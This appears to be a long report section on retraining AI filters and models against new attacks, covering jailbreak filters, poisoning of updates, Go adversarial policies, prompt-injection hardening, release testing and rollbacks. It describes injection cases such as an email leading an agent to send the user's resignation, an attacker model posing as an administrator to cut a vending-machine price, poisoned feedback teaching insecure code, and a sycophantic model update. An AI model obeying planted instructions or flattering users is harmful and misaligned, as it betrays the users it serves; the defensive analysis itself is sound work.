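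Letting the filter find its own examples can save time. *AdaptiveGuard* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) describes a small filter that updates itself when an anomaly score marks a prompt as unfamiliar. The filter needed a median of two update steps to reach its best performance against a new attack. Afterwards, it still had an F1 score of about 85 out of 100 on familiar prompts. F1 falls with both missed attacks and false alarms.

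Ming and colleagues tested this system on their six threats. Its detector never flagged the two kinds of misinformation, because the prompts looked like ordinary text, so the filter never adapted to them. This system competes with their own, but the result fits the known weakness of such scores.

Sangfor searches for unknown threats by grouping conversations that lie far from the training data. It sends a group to its security team only when the group contains at least 30 conversations, so it can miss a careful attacker who sends five messages.

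### Whether the next attack resembles the last one

The generated variants help only if attackers stay close to the strategy that the operator has seen. Sangfor's results suggest that protection extends to other versions of the same technique. The company tested the filter on published attacks that relied on its three jailbreak techniques but were not used to train the filter. The filter's F1 scores were between 71 and 82 before the updates and between 92 and 97 after them.

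Protection against a different technique is much weaker. The last of Sangfor's six updates targeted requests disguised in mathematical symbols. The filter scored 58 on this threat before any updates. The first five updates, which targeted other threats, two of them jailbreak techniques, raised the score only to 69, and the sixth raised it to 97. Anthropic is more hopeful, citing earlier tests in which defending against one category of jailbreak also helped against entirely new ones. These findings are compatible, since Sangfor's filter did improve a little, but an operator should expect to need a separate update for each new family of attacks.

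Attackers can also adapt to the update. Peng and colleagues warned that people who knew about the technique might design attacks with it in mind, and left the question for later research. Two 2026 studies train filters against an attacker that keeps adapting.

*DARWIN* (Qi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) alternates between running an automated attacker that searches for ways past the current filter and training the filter on what it finds. It also disguises harmless prompts in the same ways as harmful ones. The resulting filter caught an average of 95.0% of harmful prompts across nine benchmarks and let through nearly all ordinary harmless ones. But the same attacker succeeded more than 92% of the time against models from two earlier projects that had also trained attack and defence together, though they trained the main model instead of a filter. Training against one adaptive attacker evidently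 doesn't guarantee safety against another, and the *DARWIN* filter may have the same weakness.

In *FORK*, Man, Shang and colleagues (2026) describe a filter that uses a language model to check an agent's actions against written rules. An operator can update the filter by editing the rules and can move them to another model without retraining. The researchers developed the rules over four rounds against an attacker that read every refusal and changed its approach. They kept using old versions of the attacker alongside the newest, because developing rules against only the newest can reopen weaknesses they had already fixed.

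On their benchmark of 677 scenarios, the rules cut the attack success rate from 78.4% to 14.1%, while the best competing filter only reduced it to 55.0%. The attacker had five attempts at each scenario and could adapt between them, which makes this a much harder test than a fixed list of jailbreaks. However, the rules stayed fixed during the test, so the experiment doesn't show whether repeated updates would keep pace with an adapting attacker.

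*FORK* also compares what a filter can tell the user after blocking something. An agent with a legitimate task needs to know what went wrong, but an attacker can read the same message. The attack success rate was 30.3% when the filter explained nothing, 39.3% with explanations based on hand-written rules, and 31.1% with explanations based on the learned rules, so most of the added risk came from how the messages were written. A good message points the agent back to the user's request without naming a condition that an attacker could fake.

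### Attacks on the update itself

An operator who retrains a filter on attackers' prompts lets attackers supply some of its training data. *Rapid Poison* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) showed that hidden instructions in submitted jailbreaks can corrupt the variants generated from them, making the retrained filter block chosen kinds of harmless request or miss harmful ones. Generating variants lets the filter learn from a few attacks, but it also multiplies the damage from a poisoned one. With at most 1% of the training data corrupted, the filter wrongly blocked up to 100% of the targeted harmless requests in one set of tests and missed up to 96% of harmful ones in another.

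Huang and colleagues tested two defences. A language model that screened incoming jailbreaks missed about 10% of the corrupted ones. Replacing the model that writes the variants with one trained to resist prompt injection worked better, and cut the false positive rate in one attack from 98% to zero. The tests used fixed attacks, and Huang and colleagues caution that an adaptive attacker might get past this defence too.

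Sangfor keeps a person at the start of each update, partly to make the process hard to poison. That person needs to check for hidden instructions as well as confirm that the jailbreak works, because a corrupted report can contain a real jailbreak. Reading a sample of the variants should also help, since many of the corrupted ones would contain no harmful request.

### When one success is enough

With rapid updating, some attacks will succeed before the filter improves. This is tolerable if each success does little harm. Peng and colleagues say that rapid updating alone may be inadequate when a single answer can directly cause substantial damage.

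In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) suggest a way to measure this assumption. Their hypothetical developer has a red team record how many harmful requests it gets the model to answer per hour spent evading the safeguards. The developer evaluates some defences separately, including updates every 24 hours, then combines the results to estimate how much the model helps someone trying to cause large-scale harm.

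Suppose a jailbreak yields 20 useful answers a day and a weapons project needs 60. If the filter is updated after one day, the attacker has only 20 answers and needs a new jailbreak to get the rest. An update after ten days is too late, because the attacker has all 60 answers by the end of the third day. If the project needs only one answer, an update after one day is also too late.

Anthropic's safety argument relies on attackers needing help throughout a long project. The company expected highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks to be available on at most one day in every five to ten, so someone who needs advice throughout a month of laboratory work would lack access most of the time. Someone who needs only one answer can wait for the next jailbreak, and Anthropic acknowledges that its protection is weaker in that case. It also concedes that an attacker might get a detailed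 plan in one sitting and carry it out over months without further help.

In 2025 most of the jailbreaks the company's testers found made the model's answers noticeably worse, so the company could point to some extra protection. That is less reassuring now that *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) has found, in a study of 28 jailbreaks, that jailbroken models stay capable. Most of those jailbreaks came from experienced red-teamers who had attacked deployed safeguards. If a jailbroken model is as capable as an unguarded one, each answer that gets out before the update is more useful to the attacker.

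Agents raise the same problem with more ordinary harms. Quickly retraining the filter can stop an attack from spreading to other users, but it does not undo a payment the agent has already sent or recover a private file it has forwarded. Preventing the first successful attack still depends on least privilege, which means giving the agent only the permissions its task requires.

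## Retraining the model against new kinds of attack

An updated filter can block a jailbreak against a chatbot, but the model behind the filter remains just as vulnerable. Many systems have no separate filter. An attacker who wants a wrong label from an image classifier attacks the classifier itself, so the operator has to retrain it. Retraining usually takes longer than updating a filter, and it can destroy defences the model already had.

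### What a resilient system has to achieve

In their paper on adversarial resilience, Dai and colleagues set four conditions that a system must meet when attackers discover a new kind of attack at time t′. Let M be the model in use at a given time. K_old is the set of attack spaces that attackers knew before t′, and K_new is K_old plus the new one. L(M, K) is M's error when attackers may use anything in K.

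| Condition | In symbols |
|---|---|
| Error on the old attacks stays low | L(M at t′, K_old) ≤ δₖ |
| The new attack may raise the error, but only up to a limit | L(M at t′, K_new) ≤ δᵤ, where δᵤ ≥ δₖ |
| An updated model soon brings the error back down | L(M at t′ + Δt, K_new) ≤ δₖ |
| Error on ordinary inputs stays low at all times | average of ℓ(M(x), y) ≤ δ_c |

Suppose a marketplace uses a classifier to keep pictures of banned goods off its site. It allows error rates of up to δₖ = 10% under known attacks, δᵤ = 40% when new attacks are included, and δ_c = 5% on ordinary pictures, and it has Δt = 7 days to adapt to a new attack. On 1 March, sellers discover that warping a picture can get it past the classifier. The error rate is 8% under the old attacks, 35% when sellers can also use warping, and 4% on ordinary pictures. All three are within the limits, but by 8 March the marketplace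 needs a model with an error rate of at most 10% when sellers can use either the old attacks or warping.

Suppose a retrained model is ready on 6 March and mislabels only 6% of warped pictures, but its error rate under the old attacks has risen to 15%. The marketplace has failed, because sellers can go back to the old attacks. It would also fail if the model handled every attack well but mislabelled 7% of ordinary pictures.

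The seven days start when attackers discover the attack. If the marketplace doesn't notice the warping until 5 March, it has three days left. It also has only the altered pictures to train on, perhaps just a few, without the originals or the correct labels.

Dai and colleagues therefore propose an easier problem, which they call continual adaptive robustness. The defender learns about new types of attack one after another and gets a full description of each, for instance from a published paper. It can then make as many examples as it needs by applying the attack to its own labelled pictures, so it doesn't have to train on material from attackers, which might be poisoned.

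In this version, Δt starts when the defender learns of the attack. Until then the error only has to stay below δᵤ, even if the attack circulates unnoticed for a year. A method can therefore meet the standard even when the exposure window is very long.

### A penalty that prepares a model for later attacks

*Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues, 2025) presents the first defence designed for this easier problem. The paper starts from a limit on how much worse a model can do under one attack than under another.

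A classifier h gives every class a score, called a logit, and picks the class with the highest one. An attack works by shifting these scores. Let d₁(x) be the furthest that the first attack can shift the scores for an input x:

d₁(x) = max over x′ in C₁(x) of ‖h(x′) − h(x)‖₂

Here C₁(x) is the set of altered inputs that the attack allows, and d₂(x) is the same quantity for the second attack. If L₁ and L₂ are the average losses under the two attacks and L₁ is the larger, then with probability at least 1 − ρ

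L₁ − L₂ ≤ M₁ × (average of d₁(x) + d₂(x) over n examples) + D

M₁ limits how fast the loss can change as the scores change. The term D = M₂ √(ln(2/ρ) / 2n) accounts for sampling error, where M₂ is the largest possible loss. With n = 10,000 examples, a loss between 0 and 1, and ρ = 0.05, D is only about 0.014.

If neither attack can shift the scores far, the model does about equally well under both. But nobody can measure d₂ for an attack that doesn't exist yet, so the defender can only reduce d₁ and hope that the scores also become steadier under other alterations. The bound is a good reason to try this, but it doesn't guarantee that it will work.

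The method adds a penalty to ordinary adversarial training. The model tries to minimise

loss on attacked images + λ × average of d(x)

where λ sets the weight of the penalty. Training then goes as follows:

1. Train the model on the first known attack, with the penalty, for 100 passes through the data.
2. When a new attack appears, pick one known attack for each batch of images, choosing more often those that currently cause the most errors.
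3. Alter the images with that attack and adjust the model to reduce the loss and the penalty.
4. Continue for ten passes, release the updated model, and return to step 2 when the next attack appears.

The main experiment used CIFAR-10 and introduced four attacks in turn: changes limited by straight-line distance, warping, pixel changes of up to 8 steps, and recolouring. The penalty helped even before the first update. A model trained only on the first attack correctly classified 2.08% of warped images without the penalty and 48.23% with it. The penalty reduced accuracy on ordinary images by less than two percentage points, but it doubled the initial training time.

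After all four attacks had appeared, the results were:

| Attacks used in each update | Penalty | Accuracy on ordinary images | Accuracy under the worst of the four attacks | Hours for the last update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the newest | No | 90.41% | 2.49% | 3.11 |
| Only the newest | Yes | 90.45% | 19.20% | 4.24 |
| One known attack per batch | No | 86.64% | 29.44% | 2.34 |
| One known attack per batch | Yes | 87.62% | 34.92% | 3.35 |
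| The most harmful known attack for each image | No | 83.64% | 36.02% | 8.45 |

The method in the last row did slightly better against the worst attack than the method with the penalty. The penalty shortens later retraining but slows the initial training, so both methods took about 27 hours over the whole sequence. An operator who wants a short exposure window should probably still prefer the penalty, because it moves much of the work to before release, when nobody is exploiting the new attack.

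Updating the model took much less time than training a new one. Training from scratch on the most harmful of the four attacks took 61 hours and reached 37.44%. On two other image datasets, however, Dai and colleagues found that training from scratch gave better results than updating.

None of these models would satisfy a demanding operator. Even at 37% accuracy, an attacker who can choose among four attacks, all fully known to the defender, succeeds on more than 60% of images.

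### Why a model loses its old defences

The first row of the table shows what researchers call catastrophic forgetting. A neural network uses the same weights for everything it has learned, and training on a new attack changes those weights to reduce errors on that attack. If the training data contains no old attacks, training does not penalise changes that ruin old defences.

For example, just after training on the warping attack, the model without the penalty was right on 54.50% of warped images. Its accuracy on them fell to 11.17% after the next update, for pixel changes, and to 3.93% after the one for recolouring, about the same as before it trained on warping. With the penalty, the figures at the same three points were 61.50%, 47.33% and 25.77%, so the model still lost accuracy, but more slowly.

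Continuing to train on the old attacks works better. Models trained on all known attacks finished at 44.81% on warped images without the penalty and 58.50% with it. The operator therefore has to keep the old attacks, or the means to generate them, for as long as the system runs. Even during a long period without attacks, a model that keeps updating on ordinary inputs can forget how to handle altered ones.

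### The Go programs that kept losing

The image experiments tested every model against a fixed list of attack types. Researchers have run a harder test with Go, training a new attacker against each retrained program.

KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, plays far better than any human, but *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) presented an attacking program that regularly beat it, even though amateurs can beat the attacker. The attacker leads KataGo to form a ring of stones around a small group. KataGo wrongly evaluates the ring as safe, and the attacker captures the ring. This "cyclic" attack worked even when KataGo searched up to ten million positions per move, and one of the researchers learned to carry it out by hand.

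KataGo's developer began retraining against the attack in December 2022. KataGo learns by playing itself, and the developer started 0.08% of these games from hand-written positions based on the attack, later raising the share to a few tenths of a percent. The retrained program stopped losing to the original attacker.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) then trained new attackers against the retrained versions. Such an attacker plays many games against a frozen copy of KataGo and can query the copy's network for its reply to any move. One attacker found a different trick, in which KataGo gives away two stones and then can't recapture because a rule forbids repeating an earlier position. Training this attacker took only 6% as much computation as training KataGo. KataGo's developer added examples of the new attacks to its training in February 2024,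 but by May another cyclic attacker was winning.

The researchers also tried two defences of their own. In the first, they spent nine rounds alternating between training an attacker and training KataGo, which played 18% of its games against the latest attacker. In the second, they replaced KataGo's network with a vision transformer, in case the old design caused the blind spot.

| Program under attack | Attacker | Positions searched per move | Attacker's win rate |
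|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, before retraining | Original cyclic | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | New cyclic | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | New cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Two-stone gift | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | New cyclic | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Attacker from the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Separately trained cyclic | 512 | 81% |
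| KataGo after nine rounds | Separately trained cyclic | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | New cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

Retraining made the attacks harder. The separately trained attacker in the table rarely won when KataGo searched 4,096 positions, whereas the original attacker had beaten the original KataGo almost every time at that setting. But KataGo is superhuman even when it searches only 64 positions, and no version was safe from every new attacker.

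Most of the successful attackers used variants of the same trick. A person who understands why the ring is in danger can defend against all of these variants, but KataGo apparently learned to handle particular shapes without learning the general idea. During the nine rounds, each retrained version usually beat the attackers it had trained against, so a test against those attackers alone would have suggested that the problem was solved.

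Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack took little computation, and they think a large enough collection of attacks might protect a Go program fully. The nine-round experiment ran short of attacks because finding them took 18 times as much computation as training the defence. A company could also make attacks harder to find by not letting outsiders query its network freely. This would not protect the network completely, since the original attacker won 2.5% of its games against the vision transformer without having trained against it.

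### Hardening language models against prompt injection

Developers also retrain language models to resist prompt injection. They first need to know how well a model already resists it, and *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes how Google DeepMind tests Gemini against such attacks.

Google has since made retraining against new attacks routine. Gavish (2026) explains in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that the company catalogues attacks from its red teams, outside researchers and public reports, then generates variants of each. It uses some variants to retrain its defences and others to test them. It also trains Gemini itself to ignore planted instructions and carry on with the user's request. For urgent threats, it first changes a setting, such as which tools the assistant may use one after another,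 because this takes effect sooner than retraining. Gavish reports that the hardening has made attacks less successful without making Gemini less efficient, but gives no figures.

OpenAI puts more effort into finding attacks itself. It trained a language model to write prompt injections against the browser agent in ChatGPT Atlas, rewarding the model when they worked. This attacker model sends a draft to a simulator, which runs the agent and returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions. The attacker model then revises the draft and tries again. It has an advantage over outside attackers because they can't see the agent's reasoning.

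One attack it found was an email that made the agent send the user's resignation to the chief executive when the user had asked for an out-of-office reply. OpenAI retrained the agent and released the new version to all Atlas users in December 2025. The Decoder reports that the updated agent caught this injection and asked the user how to proceed. OpenAI gave no success rates from before and after the update, so the announcement does not show how much it helped against other injections.

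*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes a stronger attacker trained alongside many defending models. The attacker was rewarded when a prompt injection worked, and the defenders were rewarded for resisting it and finishing the user's task. With a single defender, the attacker tended to settle on a narrow class of attacks, whereas a varied group made it look for each model's particular weaknesses. The run used about as much computation as the reinforcement learning for one of OpenAI's recent production models, an amount few other organisations could afford.

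GPT-Red found a working attack against GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human red-teamers, according to OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026). It also attacked an AI agent running a real vending machine in OpenAI's office. It posed as a trusted administrator and got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents.

OpenAI then trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks. How robust the new model looks depends heavily on the test:

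| Attacks on GPT-5.6 | Share that succeeded |
|---|---|
| GPT-Red's direct injections, placed in the conversation itself | 0.05% |
| GPT-Red's injections in outside material, in scenarios from a 2025 contest | Under 4% |
| Text that imitates the model's own reasoning | 4.1%, down from 94.8% for GPT-5.1 |
| Strong attacks and whole types of task that OpenAI kept out of training | From 11% to just under 50% |

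The last row is the most relevant to unforeseen attacks, and its result is much less impressive than the 0.05%. The test is harsh, because OpenAI deliberately kept some of the strongest attacks for it and grading errors make a perfect score impossible in some cases. Even so, an operator should expect GPT-5.6 to do considerably worse on an unfamiliar kind of task than it did in its best results.

The Go experiments suggest another reason for caution, because the retrained versions of KataGo did well against earlier attackers and then lost to new ones. GPT-Red was likewise an earlier attacker, having finished training before OpenAI used it to train GPT-5.6. In the contest scenarios it could query GPT-5.6 and revise its attacks, but it had never trained against that model. OpenAI plans to keep training stronger attackers, and results from one trained against GPT-5.6 would be more informative.

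Under its threat model, GPT-Red could alter only one tool response or a limited set of unprivileged files, which would exclude an attack that combines instructions from several emails. Wallace and colleagues add that GPT-Red had less training on images, long conversations and jailbreaks.

The training seems to have done little harm to GPT-5.6's performance in ordinary use. OpenAI found no loss of general ability and no sign that the model had become safer just by refusing more. By contrast, adversarial training usually lowers image classifiers' accuracy on ordinary images.

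Anthropic also uses reinforcement learning to make Claude resist prompt injections. It tested Claude Opus 4.5 in a browser against an attacker that adapted across 100 attempts in each environment. Anthropic warned that an attack success rate of 1% "still represents meaningful risk". At that rate, an agent that meets 1,000 such attacks would follow about ten of them.

### What regular retraining costs a malware filter

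Tests by Kan and colleagues showed that malware filters get worse with age even when nobody invents a new type of attack, so an operator has to decide how often to retrain them.

Consider an invented filter that meets 10,000 malicious apps a month. It catches 95% of them in the month after training, and one percentage point fewer in each month that follows. Every retraining needs 5,000 newly labelled apps, and an analyst takes five minutes to label each one. Over four years, the choice looks like this:

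| Retraining | Average share caught | Malicious apps missed | Analyst hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 71.5% | 136,800 | 0 |
| Once a year | 89.5% | 50,400 | 1,250 |
| Once a month | 95.0% | 24,000 | about 19,600 |

Yearly retraining catches 69 additional malicious apps for each hour of labelling. Retraining monthly instead of yearly catches only about 1.4 more for each additional hour. The extra labelling may still be worthwhile if one missed app can shut down a hospital, but the money might do more good elsewhere.

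Analysts can save time by labelling only the apps that the filter finds hardest to classify. If 500 well-chosen apps were enough each time, monthly retraining would take about 1,960 hours over the four years. But the filter can misclassify a new kind of malware with high confidence, in which case analysts would not choose those apps for labelling.

If reliable labels take three months to arrive, even a filter that retrains every month learns from apps that are three months old, and it would catch about 92% instead of 95%. Provisional labels would shorten the delay, but some would be wrong, and the filter would learn those mistakes.

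A filter trained only on last year's apps takes little computation to update, but it may stop detecting older malware, which criminals can easily reuse. Keeping all the old data, as Sangfor does for its chatbot filter, makes each training run larger than the last. A sensible compromise is to discard near-identical copies but keep some examples of every old malware family, including those that nobody has seen for years.

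## Testing an update and releasing it safely

A retrained filter or model may stop the new attack and still be worse than the version it replaces, for instance because it lets an old attack back in or blocks thousands of harmless users. Developers can catch many of these faults by running the same checks on every update, in roughly this order:

| Check | What the team does | What failure looks like |
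|---|---|---|
| Replay | Runs every attack it has on file against the update | An attack that the old version stopped works again |
| Variants | Rewords, translates or otherwise alters the new attack | The original fails but altered versions succeed |
| Informed attack | Tells testers how the fix works and asks them to get around it | The testers succeed within hours |
| Harmless requests | Sends ordinary and borderline requests | The update blocks noticeably more of them than before |
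| Silent run | Gives live traffic to both versions but uses only the old one's decisions | The new version would block requests that reviewers find harmless |
| Staged release | Moves users to the update in growing groups | Errors, complaints or blocks rise in the first group |
| Way back | Keeps the old version ready and practises restoring it | Restoring it takes days, or nobody has the old settings |

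Quick automatic checks come first, so that expert testers don't spend days on an update that would have failed a replay within an hour. If the team changes the update after a failure, it should rerun the earlier checks, because those results came from a different version of the system. In an emergency, the team may have to cut the expert testing short. There is less reason to skip the replay or the harmless requests, because both are quick.

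Testers should replay each attack repeatedly, because an attack that works one time in ten needs 29 replays for a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. They should also replay attacks unrelated to the fix, since retraining can undo a model's old defences.

Testers need to know how the fix works because real attackers will work out much of that by trial and error. It also helps if the testers didn't build the fix. Anthropic had two outside organisations test the cyber safeguards on Claude Fable 5.1, released in September 2026, and Gray Swan ran automated attacks. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak, but there may be less severe ones.

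### What 300 failed attacks show

Suppose testers make 300 independent attempts and none succeeds. If each attempt has a chance p of success, the chance of 300 failures is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. Setting this to 5% gives the highest success rate that is still plausible at the usual 95% confidence level:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 1%

If no attack succeeds in testing, dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives an approximate 95% upper confidence bound on the attack success rate. The true rate may be far lower, but the test can't show that. Even a 1% rate gives a persistent attacker good odds, because the chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

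| Test attempts, none successful | Highest plausible success rate | Attacker's chance of success in 100 attempts at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | over 99.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 63% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 9.5% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1.0% |

These figures depend on the attempts being independent, and test attacks often aren't. If a language model writes 30 wordings of each of ten ideas, and all the wordings of an idea succeed or fail together, the team has in effect run only ten tests, and the highest plausible rate is 26%.

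Published success rates are hard to interpret without the number of attempts. For example, Anthropic reported that its new Fable 5 classifier blocks more than 99% of attempts, but its announcement did not say how many were made. Testers would need about 300 attempts to support that figure at 95% confidence if none succeeded, or about 470 if one did.

Even 30,000 failed attempts would not set such a limit for an adaptive attacker. The calculation covers future attempts chosen in the same way as the test attempts, but an attacker looks for the ones that work. Suppose one possible wording in a million gets past a filter. A random test of 300 wordings has a 0.03% chance of including one that works. An attacker who finds one by studying the filter can reuse it with a success rate close to 100%. This is how the defences in *The Attacker Moves Second* could have reported attack success rates near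 zero and then fail against adapted attacks.

Reusing the test set makes the problem worse. If one of the 300 attempts succeeds and the team fixes that case, a second run will probably show no successes. But the team has fitted the update to the test, so it needs new attacks to measure the success rate again. For adaptive attackers, it is more useful to report how many hours skilled testers needed to get through the defence and what they knew about it.

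### Counting harmless requests

Small increases in false positives are hard to detect before release. If the old filter blocks 0.10% of harmless requests and the new one blocks 0.15%, a test on 10,000 harmless requests would produce about 10 and 15 blocks, a difference that could easily be chance. On a million requests, the counts would be about 1,000 and 1,500, which would be conclusive evidence of an increase.

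A silent run can provide that many requests. It also saves reviewers work, because they read only the cases where the two versions disagree. Suppose the new filter would block 700 requests that the old one allows, and allow 200 that the old one blocks. Reviewers would read those 900 exchanges instead of a million. But a silent run can't show how attackers will respond to the new filter, because they still see only the old one's decisions. It is also less informative for agents, since blocking an action would change what the agent does next.

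A change in the rules about what a model may do can make its classifier look more accurate than it is. Anthropic expected users of its coding tool to see about 60% fewer interventions per session from Fable 5.1's cyber safeguards. Part of that expected drop came from a decision to let the model look for software vulnerabilities, which the company had previously tried to restrict. Comparing the old and new classifiers on requests that both sets of rules allow would separate the effect of the classifier from that of the rule change.

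Excessive blocking also drives customers away. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) quotes the founder of a company that routes requests between models, who said his users wanted to rely less on Claude partly because of these interventions.

### Releasing in stages

Security teams are most tempted to skip a staged release when they are hurrying to block an attack. CrowdStrike, a security software company, staged its software releases and let customers stay one or two versions behind. But it sent out "Rapid Response Content", which updates the software's threat detection, by a separate route. On 19 July 2024, a faulty update of this kind crashed Windows computers worldwide. According to Cybersecurity Help's *CrowdStrike publishes final root cause analysis of Falcon Sensor outages*, the fault involved a feature that CrowdStrike had added to improve detection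 of novel attack techniques. TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage* reports that Rapid Response Content had not gone through the same tests and reviews as software updates.

Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for many websites, had a similar failure in December 2025 while protecting customers from a newly disclosed flaw. Cyber Daily's *Cloudflare’s own goal briefly disrupts more than a quarter of its web* (2025) reports that engineers turned off an internal testing tool during this work and that the change reached the whole network at once. According to Cloudflare (2025), the failure lasted about 25 minutes and affected customers who account for about 28% of the web traffic the company serves. Both cases involved conventional software, but an AI company that rushes out a new filter runs the same risk.

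Releasing an update in stages limits the number of requests a faulty update affects. Suppose a service handles a million harmless requests a day, and a faulty update blocks 5% of them instead of 0.1%. If the update goes to everyone and the team takes two hours to notice, it blocks about 4,200 harmless requests. If it goes to 1% of users, it blocks about 42 in the same two hours. The team could still notice the fault easily, because it would expect only about one block in that group. A rise from 0.1% to 0.2% would mean about two blocks instead of one, so the team could detect it only at a later stage.

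Staging also leaves some users unprotected for longer. Suppose a jailbreak succeeds 80 times a day, and the update covers 1% of users for two hours, 10% for the next six and 50% for the next 16. If the update stops the jailbreak completely, the delay allows about 51 successes that an immediate release would have prevented. If attackers move to accounts that don't have the update yet, nearly all 80 attempts could still succeed, so the team should keep any temporary filter running until the update reaches everyone.

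### A way back

OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025 passed its tests but had to be withdrawn because it made ChatGPT sycophantic, meaning that the model flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. The update was not a response to an attack, but its failure is unusually well documented. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the automated evaluations generally looked good, as did the A/B test, which compares how people respond to the old and new versions. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway and later called this the wrong decision.

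OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, and the A/B test was a poor substitute because people often like flattery. User ratings would be just as poor a test of a security update, since someone who gets a forbidden answer is unlikely to complain about it.

OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday, 25 April, and by Sunday something was clearly wrong. The company changed the model's instructions that night as a stopgap, then on Monday began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours. A smaller operator that had never practised a rollback would probably take longer.

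Rolling back a security update brings back the weakness it fixed, so the operator needs a temporary filter or other containment ready. *Towards Secure MLOps* (2025), a survey of security in machine-learning operations, describes version control for data, settings and code, and an approval step that combines automated tests with human review. For a chatbot, the saved version should also include the filter's threshold, the model's instructions and its tool permissions, because restoring only the model could produce an untested combination of model and settings.

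### When attackers supply the training data

Updating a system gives attackers another way to attack it if it learns from what users write or do. The best-known example is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter on 23 March 2016 and withdrew about 16 hours later, after it posted racist and sexist messages. Deloitte describes this as data poisoning, in which trolls exploited Microsoft's retraining of Tay on its conversations. Peter Lee, a Microsoft executive, wrote that the company had made "a critical oversight for this specific attack", but PCWorld noted that he did not say how the attack worked.

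Tay posted many of its offensive messages because users told it to "repeat after me", which requires no learning. IEEE Spectrum's *In 2016, Microsoft’s Racist Chatbot Revealed the Dangers of Online Conversation* (2019) says that Tay also picked up users' language and repeated it unprompted. In its example, Tay answered an innocent question about the comedian Ricky Gervais with a remark about Hitler. Tay may have learned this from users, but Microsoft had also trained it on public data, which might have contained similar remarks. It is therefore unclear how much the attack, which Microsoft had not foreseen, changed what Tay had learned.

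A week later, Microsoft accidentally put Tay back online during testing, and the bot misbehaved again. An operator that keeps a withdrawn version should restrict who can switch it on.

Wolf, Miller and Grodzinsky argue in *Why We Should Have Seen That Coming* (2017) that developers of software that learns from the public have an additional burden of care. Newer experiments support this view. In *LLM Hypnosis* (2025), Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues simulated an attacker who can only write prompts and vote on a chatbot's answers, then trained a small open model on the votes. In one test, the model chose false financial news over an accurate statement 34% of the time before the attack and 80.7% of the time after training on 200 poisoned votes and 1,800 ordinary ones. With 100 poisoned votes among 10,000 ordinary ones, the figure was still 73%.

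The number of poisoned votes therefore seems to matter more than their share. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) cites an earlier study which found that attackers had to corrupt at least 5% of the feedback. If a developer trains on a million votes, that would be 50,000 poisoned votes, which is far harder to arrange than 100. The studies tested different attacks, and neither shows how many poisoned votes would corrupt a large commercial model.

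The attack by Hillel and colleagues was much weaker when the model wrote its own answers. Up to 2,000 poisoned votes had little effect on what it wrote about false news or invented facts. In a preliminary test where 5,000 of 10,000 votes were poisoned, the model gave false answers only 16% of the time. The attack taught insecure programming habits more easily. After 200 poisoned votes, 60% of the model's programs contained the chosen security flaw. The model's general test scores hardly changed, so a team that checked only general ability would have released the poisoned update.

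Some systems learn from logged behaviour without retraining. *The Like Trap* (2026) studied a recommendation system that chooses posts for AI agents based on what they liked before. The attack used 200 poisoned posts in five stages, and posts from the last stage appeared mainly after 100 rounds of interaction. An operator who compares recommendations only with the previous day's could miss such a gradual change, so it makes sense to compare them with a much older baseline too.

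Operators have several ways to limit poisoning:

- They can record the provenance of each training example, meaning which account it came from, when, and which version of the model produced the answer. If an attack comes to light later, they can remove the affected examples and retrain.
- They can limit how much any one user influences an update. If each account counts once, 100 poisoned votes require 100 accounts. Anthropic reports that people who copy its models' abilities use thousands of fake accounts, so operators should treat linked accounts as one user and give new accounts less weight.
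- Reviewers can look for groups of votes that favour the same unusual claim, since nobody can read a million votes one by one.
- The team can train a second copy without the latest feedback and compare the two models' answers. This is expensive, but it shows what the feedback changed.

Mathematical guarantees are still far from covering a whole chatbot. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (2025) develops guarantees against attackers who adapt while a system keeps learning, but its experiment on human feedback used a model that scores answers with a weighted sum of text features. That model is far simpler than the language model that learns from those scores.

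### Side effects of a fix

Training for one purpose can weaken a safeguard that serves another. OpenAI believes this contributed to the sycophancy problem. Its update added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes to the training, which weakened the main training signal that had limited sycophancy. Each change in the update had looked beneficial by itself. A business that fine-tunes a model for better customer service should therefore repeat its security tests on the model with all the changes combined, even if none of them involved security.

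A defence can also make the opposite attack easier. Deloitte quotes Andrew Lohn and Wyatt Hoffman of Georgetown University, who point out that protecting an image system against attacks that hide tanks may make it easier for attackers to get the system to detect tanks that aren't there. The replay should include both kinds of attack.

A fix can also reveal the flaw it addresses. Anthropic notes that attackers can sometimes build a software exploit by studying a security patch. Attackers can do something similar with AI models if they have access to both the old and new versions, because requests that the two treat differently suggest what the developer changed. They can then try the attack that the update addressed on other companies' models and on customers who haven't updated. It is safer to warn affected developers before the release and publish the details after most customers have updated.

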